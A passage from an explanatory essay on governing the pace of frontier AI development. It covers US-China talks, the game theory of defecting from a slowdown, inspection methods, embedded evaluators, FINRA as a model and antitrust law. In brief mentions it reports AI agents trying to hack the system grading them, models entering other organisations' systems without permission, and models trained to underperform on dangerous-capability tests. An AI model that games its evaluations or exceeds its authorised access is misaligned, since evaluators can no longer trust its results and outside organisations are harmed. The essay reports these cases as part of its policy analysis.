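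*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), and could also steal American algorithms and models. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. In the example, if Chinese progress fell to ten months' worth a year, catching up would take four years instead of two. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. It should weaken as the gap closes, because a company that has nearly caught up has to make more of its own discoveries.

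The Montreal Protocol restricted trade between members and outsiders. American controls on exports of advanced chips to China have a similar effect, since they make it more expensive to compete. But a country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two governments negotiate, so China would not regain access to the chips just by accepting a limit. Governments would also find it much harder to stop people downloading a model than to stop a shipment of CFCs at a port.

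After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

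US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. None of the commitments reported from either meeting limits how fast companies in either country may develop AI.

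The Associated Press reports that Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He ranks testing before release second, a speed limit on AI that improves itself third, and a slower pace for all AI development last. The 2026 talks have not publicly produced even a ban on the dangerous uses. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the same report, called the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" because of "the current state of the world".

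### When defecting pays much more

In the five-firm example, a firm that broke the limit alone made a profit of 24 once and then nothing, while a firm that kept to it made 20 every period. Keeping to the limit was worthwhile for any firm that valued next period's profit at least one-sixth as much as this period's.

Being first could be worth far more in a race to build AI that improves itself. If a lone defector gains 100 instead of 24, restraint is at least as good as defection only when 20/(1 − *d*) ≥ 100, or *d* ≥ 0.8, where *d* is the weight a company gives to next period's profit.

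A weight of 0.8 may be harder to reach than it sounds. If each period is a year, a company that wants a 10 percent return gives next year's profit a weight of about 0.91 relative to this year's. But it must also allow for the chance that the agreement collapses for some other reason, such as a new competitor or a change of government. If it puts that chance above about 12 percent a year, the weight falls below 0.8 and the company does better by defecting now.

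The answer also depends on what happens after the defection:

| What a lone defector gets | Weight needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 24 once, then nothing | 0.17 |
| 100 once, then nothing | 0.80 |
| 100 in each of four periods before rivals notice, then nothing | 0.95 |
| 100 once, then 10 in every later period | 0.89 |
| 100 once, then 20 or more in every later period | No weight is enough |
| 100 once, then a loss of 50 in every later period | 0.53 |

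In the fifth row, one company wins the race for good. Its rivals can't punish it afterwards, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. In the last row, the race ends in accidents or a government crackdown that hurts the winner too. A company that expects this outcome has more reason to hold back. Several chief executives have warned of disaster, but each may believe their own company would be careful enough to avoid it.

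All this assumes that being first brings a large prize. The main argument for this is that a company whose models do most of its research could get far ahead of its rivals. Amodei writes that this kind of self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Another argument is the size of the potential market, which Karpf notes Anthropic has put at $30 trillion.

The counterargument is that leads in AI have so far been short. Anthropic overtook OpenAI commercially within a few years, and the two companies released their latest models in the same month. A competitor can distil a model once it is on sale, hire the people who built it, or reach the same idea independently. If rivals catch up within a few months, a defector gains only those months of extra sales, so its prize may be closer to 24 than to 100.

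On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would limit how soon it uses new models in its own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect a short delay to forfeit a huge prize, since shareholders who did should have sold. It reflects only one morning's trading, and the limit was mild. Companies' beliefs about the prize also matter more than its true size, because a company that expects 100 will race for it even if it would actually get 24.

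### What could an inspector count?

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI with the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Missiles are large enough for satellites to photograph and inspectors to count. CFC production was also fairly easy to check, because a limited number of factories made the chemicals and governments could add up the tonnes. AI has no single quantity that can be checked in this way.

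| What the limit covers | What an inspector would look at | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, how long they ran and how much electricity they used | Use more efficient methods, or improve the model after its main training run |
| Tested capabilities | Scores on dangerous tasks | Choose easy tests, or train a model to do badly on them |
| A waiting period | Days between finishing a model and using it in research | Delay declaring the model finished, or describe research as ordinary engineering |
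| Pace of internal research | Experiments, staff time and work done by AI systems | Move work into whatever the limit does not count |

Compute is the closest equivalent to tonnes of a chemical, since large data centres are hard to hide. But unlike a tonne of CFC, which does the same damage every year, a given amount of compute produces a better model as methods improve. If methods doubled in efficiency each year, a fixed cap would allow eight times as much effective training after three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold progress at the same pace.

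Testing capabilities comes closer to measuring the danger, but the result depends on the model's behaviour. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that companies still need to invest in "scientifically valid" ways of testing models, and that regulation would be weaker without them.

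Anthropic has chosen to start by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days to build each new generation and the wait adds to that. A 14-day wait would slow the company by about 10 percent, and a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range, by about 38 percent. If AI research later shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait would slow it by about a third. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks the rule is most needed.

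The true effect would be smaller if researchers kept working with the previous model during the wait. An inspector could use computer logs to check when staff first used the new model, but would still have to decide which uses count as improving the next one. Fixing a bug in the training software, for example, could be classed as research or as maintenance.

Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. This delay may overlap with one the company had already attributed to protecting its models from theft. Evaluators could confirm that the run started late, but they would need to see the original schedule to say by how much.

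In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Presumably they think existing methods are inadequate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed using embedded evaluators to check that developers comply. A team from an organisation such as METR would work inside each developer, with its own offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

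This would be a large change from the usual arrangement, in which outsiders test a model shortly before release. In the spring of 2026, METR had a month with unreleased models at four companies, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). Evaluators who visit for a month can test what the company shows them, but those based there permanently have a better chance of noticing that a training run started early or that a team skipped a safety check.

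They could also report incidents that a company would rather not disclose. Outsiders know about many AI incidents only because developers reported them. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar cases went unreported.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Amodei describes the Joint Commitment as advocating similar steps across the industry, but it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, not for the continuous access that embedded evaluators have. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI therefore did not commit to such access by signing it.

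Critics doubt that the evaluators will be independent enough. A company that invites evaluators in can choose who they are, restrict what they see, or revoke their access. Tabassi says the arrangement is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until developers settle and publish its terms. Amodei cites government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

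OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October raises a related problem. The company accuses Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the issue was how that communication took place.

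Outsiders can't yet tell which account is more accurate. A developer needs to protect secrets, including from its own staff, and evaluators need employees who will talk to them. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors had criticised the management for years, but it was engineers working alongside the operators who exposed the operators' conduct. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before any dispute, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who speak up.

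Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the industry also lacks a written standard for evaluators to apply. He proposes developing one the way international accounting rules developed. The accounting profession set up a body in 1973 to write those rules, and for decades it was "a club". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise the rules unless the body changed. From 2001 its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.

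Gadinis uses this history to argue that private bodies can write trusted standards without a government agency, but the history also shows how much those bodies depend on government. The accountants reformed their club because a regulator withheld something they wanted, and companies follow accounting rules largely because the law requires it. AI developers' standards would need a similar source of pressure.

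### What FINRA can do to a broker

The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are modeling it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, non-profit body that writes rules for American brokers and inspects them. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks its rules, and it can bar an individual from working for any member firm.

These punishments work because brokers can't easily leave FINRA. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC supervises FINRA by approving its rules and hearing appeals from the firms FINRA punishes. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. American courts are wary of letting a private body close a business without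 government review.

The planned AI authority would have voluntary membership and no government supervision, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers are still undefined. It could publish a member's failures or expel the member, but no law would stop that company from selling its models. The American chemical association was in a similar position: it threatened to expel members but never acknowledged expelling any.

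A fine would have to be very large to deter a company in a race. In the reworked example, a company gains 80 more by defecting than by holding back, so the fine has to exceed 80, compared with 4 in the original. If the authority catches half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 160. The earlier estimate was that a quarter's delay would cost Anthropic about $8 billion in revenue in the first quarter alone. With the same odds of detection, a fine based on that figure would have to approach $16 billion. The fine could be smaller if it were based on lost profit, but a voluntary association is unlikely to collect even a tenth of that $16 billion from a member.

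Khanna (2026), who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, objected that the Joint Commitment had no penalties and no timeline. The companies have since agreed on deadlines with the White House task force, but not on penalties. Khanna also argued that nobody lets nuclear operators certify and grade one another. In fact, they do so through INPO, but a federal regulator and the industry's insurer back INPO.

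Other organisations could impose the penalty instead. Wachter proposes that governments restrict AI companies' access to electricity, water and other resources that data centres need. Nvidia, which signed the Joint Commitment, could in principle refuse to sell chips to a developer that broke a limit. But it would lose the sales, and the developer might sue, alleging an illegal boycott.

Gadinis has a different objection to giving the government the job. He says that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could use a safety regulator to punish a disfavored developer, or tell it to leave a favored one alone. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers reason to take that risk seriously. But a private body without government backing may be unable to punish violators.

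### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Courts would usually apply the rule of reason to a technical standard that lets different companies' products work together.

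The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes safety a weaker antitrust defence than it sounds. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, holding that under the rule of reason a company may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make an exception on that ground.

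Suppose three AI developers agree that each will wait 60 days before releasing any new model. They would say the wait prevents accidents, but a customer could say it had to use an inferior product for 60 days because three competitors agreed not to improve theirs. A court that followed the engineers' case strictly would not weigh the prevented accidents against that harm. The developers might do better by arguing that careful testing benefits competition by making their products more attractive to customers. No court has yet decided such a case for frontier AI.

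An agreement on how to test models or report incidents is much safer legally, because each company can improve its products as fast as it likes. But companies can still misuse a safety standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to them.

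On 18 September, four consumers sued four AI companies in San Francisco over the calls to slow down. They allege that this push is an agreement between competitors to restrain product improvement. They will have to prove that the companies agreed, because similar public statements are not enough by themselves. If they win, the law entitles them to three times their losses.

Neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant. A company that refuses to join a slowdown avoids the lawsuit and may also gain customers from the companies that join, so antitrust law can make the coverage problem worse.

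Enforcing a limit on speed would also be difficult because companies would need to know one another's training schedules and release dates. Competition authorities do not want rivals to share that kind of information, and Brazil's authority objected to the soy traders' exchange of supplier information for a similar reason. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by collecting the schedules and telling companies only whether each one had kept to the limit. However, the limit itself could still be unlawful.

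Developers have safer options. Each can slow down on its own, and they can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. American law generally protects joint petitions to the government, even when the petitioners would profit. If Congress passed such a law, companies could obey it without making any agreement with one another.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wants the government to let developers coordinate before such a law exists. He wrote in September that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and he called for waivers from antitrust restrictions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety.

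Altman and Amodei are mostly talking about different things. Altman is right that safety work can begin now, because a company can admit evaluators, improve its monitoring or delay a model without asking its competitors. But a company that does this on its own still faces competitors that don't. Amodei's second step includes joint limits on the rate of progress, which the engineers' case makes risky.

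Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to an antitrust waiver. In a response to Amodei's essay, quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such an important technology. He also complained that all the companies setting the limits would come from one country. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies that would write the rules. His objection is still strong, because the leading companies could choose a pace that suits them and tests that smaller rivals would struggle to pass.

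In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime, which implies they think useful talks can go ahead under existing law.

The Trump administration is unsympathetic too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and also seek antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

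Asking for both can be consistent, since a company that wanted a slowdown by any available route would ask for a law and, because Congress is slow, for permission to start before it passes. But a company that wanted a cartel might make the same two requests, so the conditions a company accepts are better evidence of its motives. A sincere applicant should be willing to publish the agreement, let smaller companies comment on it, accept government supervision and give up the exemption after a fixed period.

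Most antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name them. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against competition at all.

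A review letter would be quicker than an act of Congress, and the department could withdraw it if the companies abused it. But the letter covers only what the department plans to do. Customers can still sue, so a letter would not have protected the four companies from the San Francisco complaint.

Some senators have tried to go further than guidance, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Such an exemption would let one developer warn the others about a new method of attack but would not let them agree to release their models more slowly.
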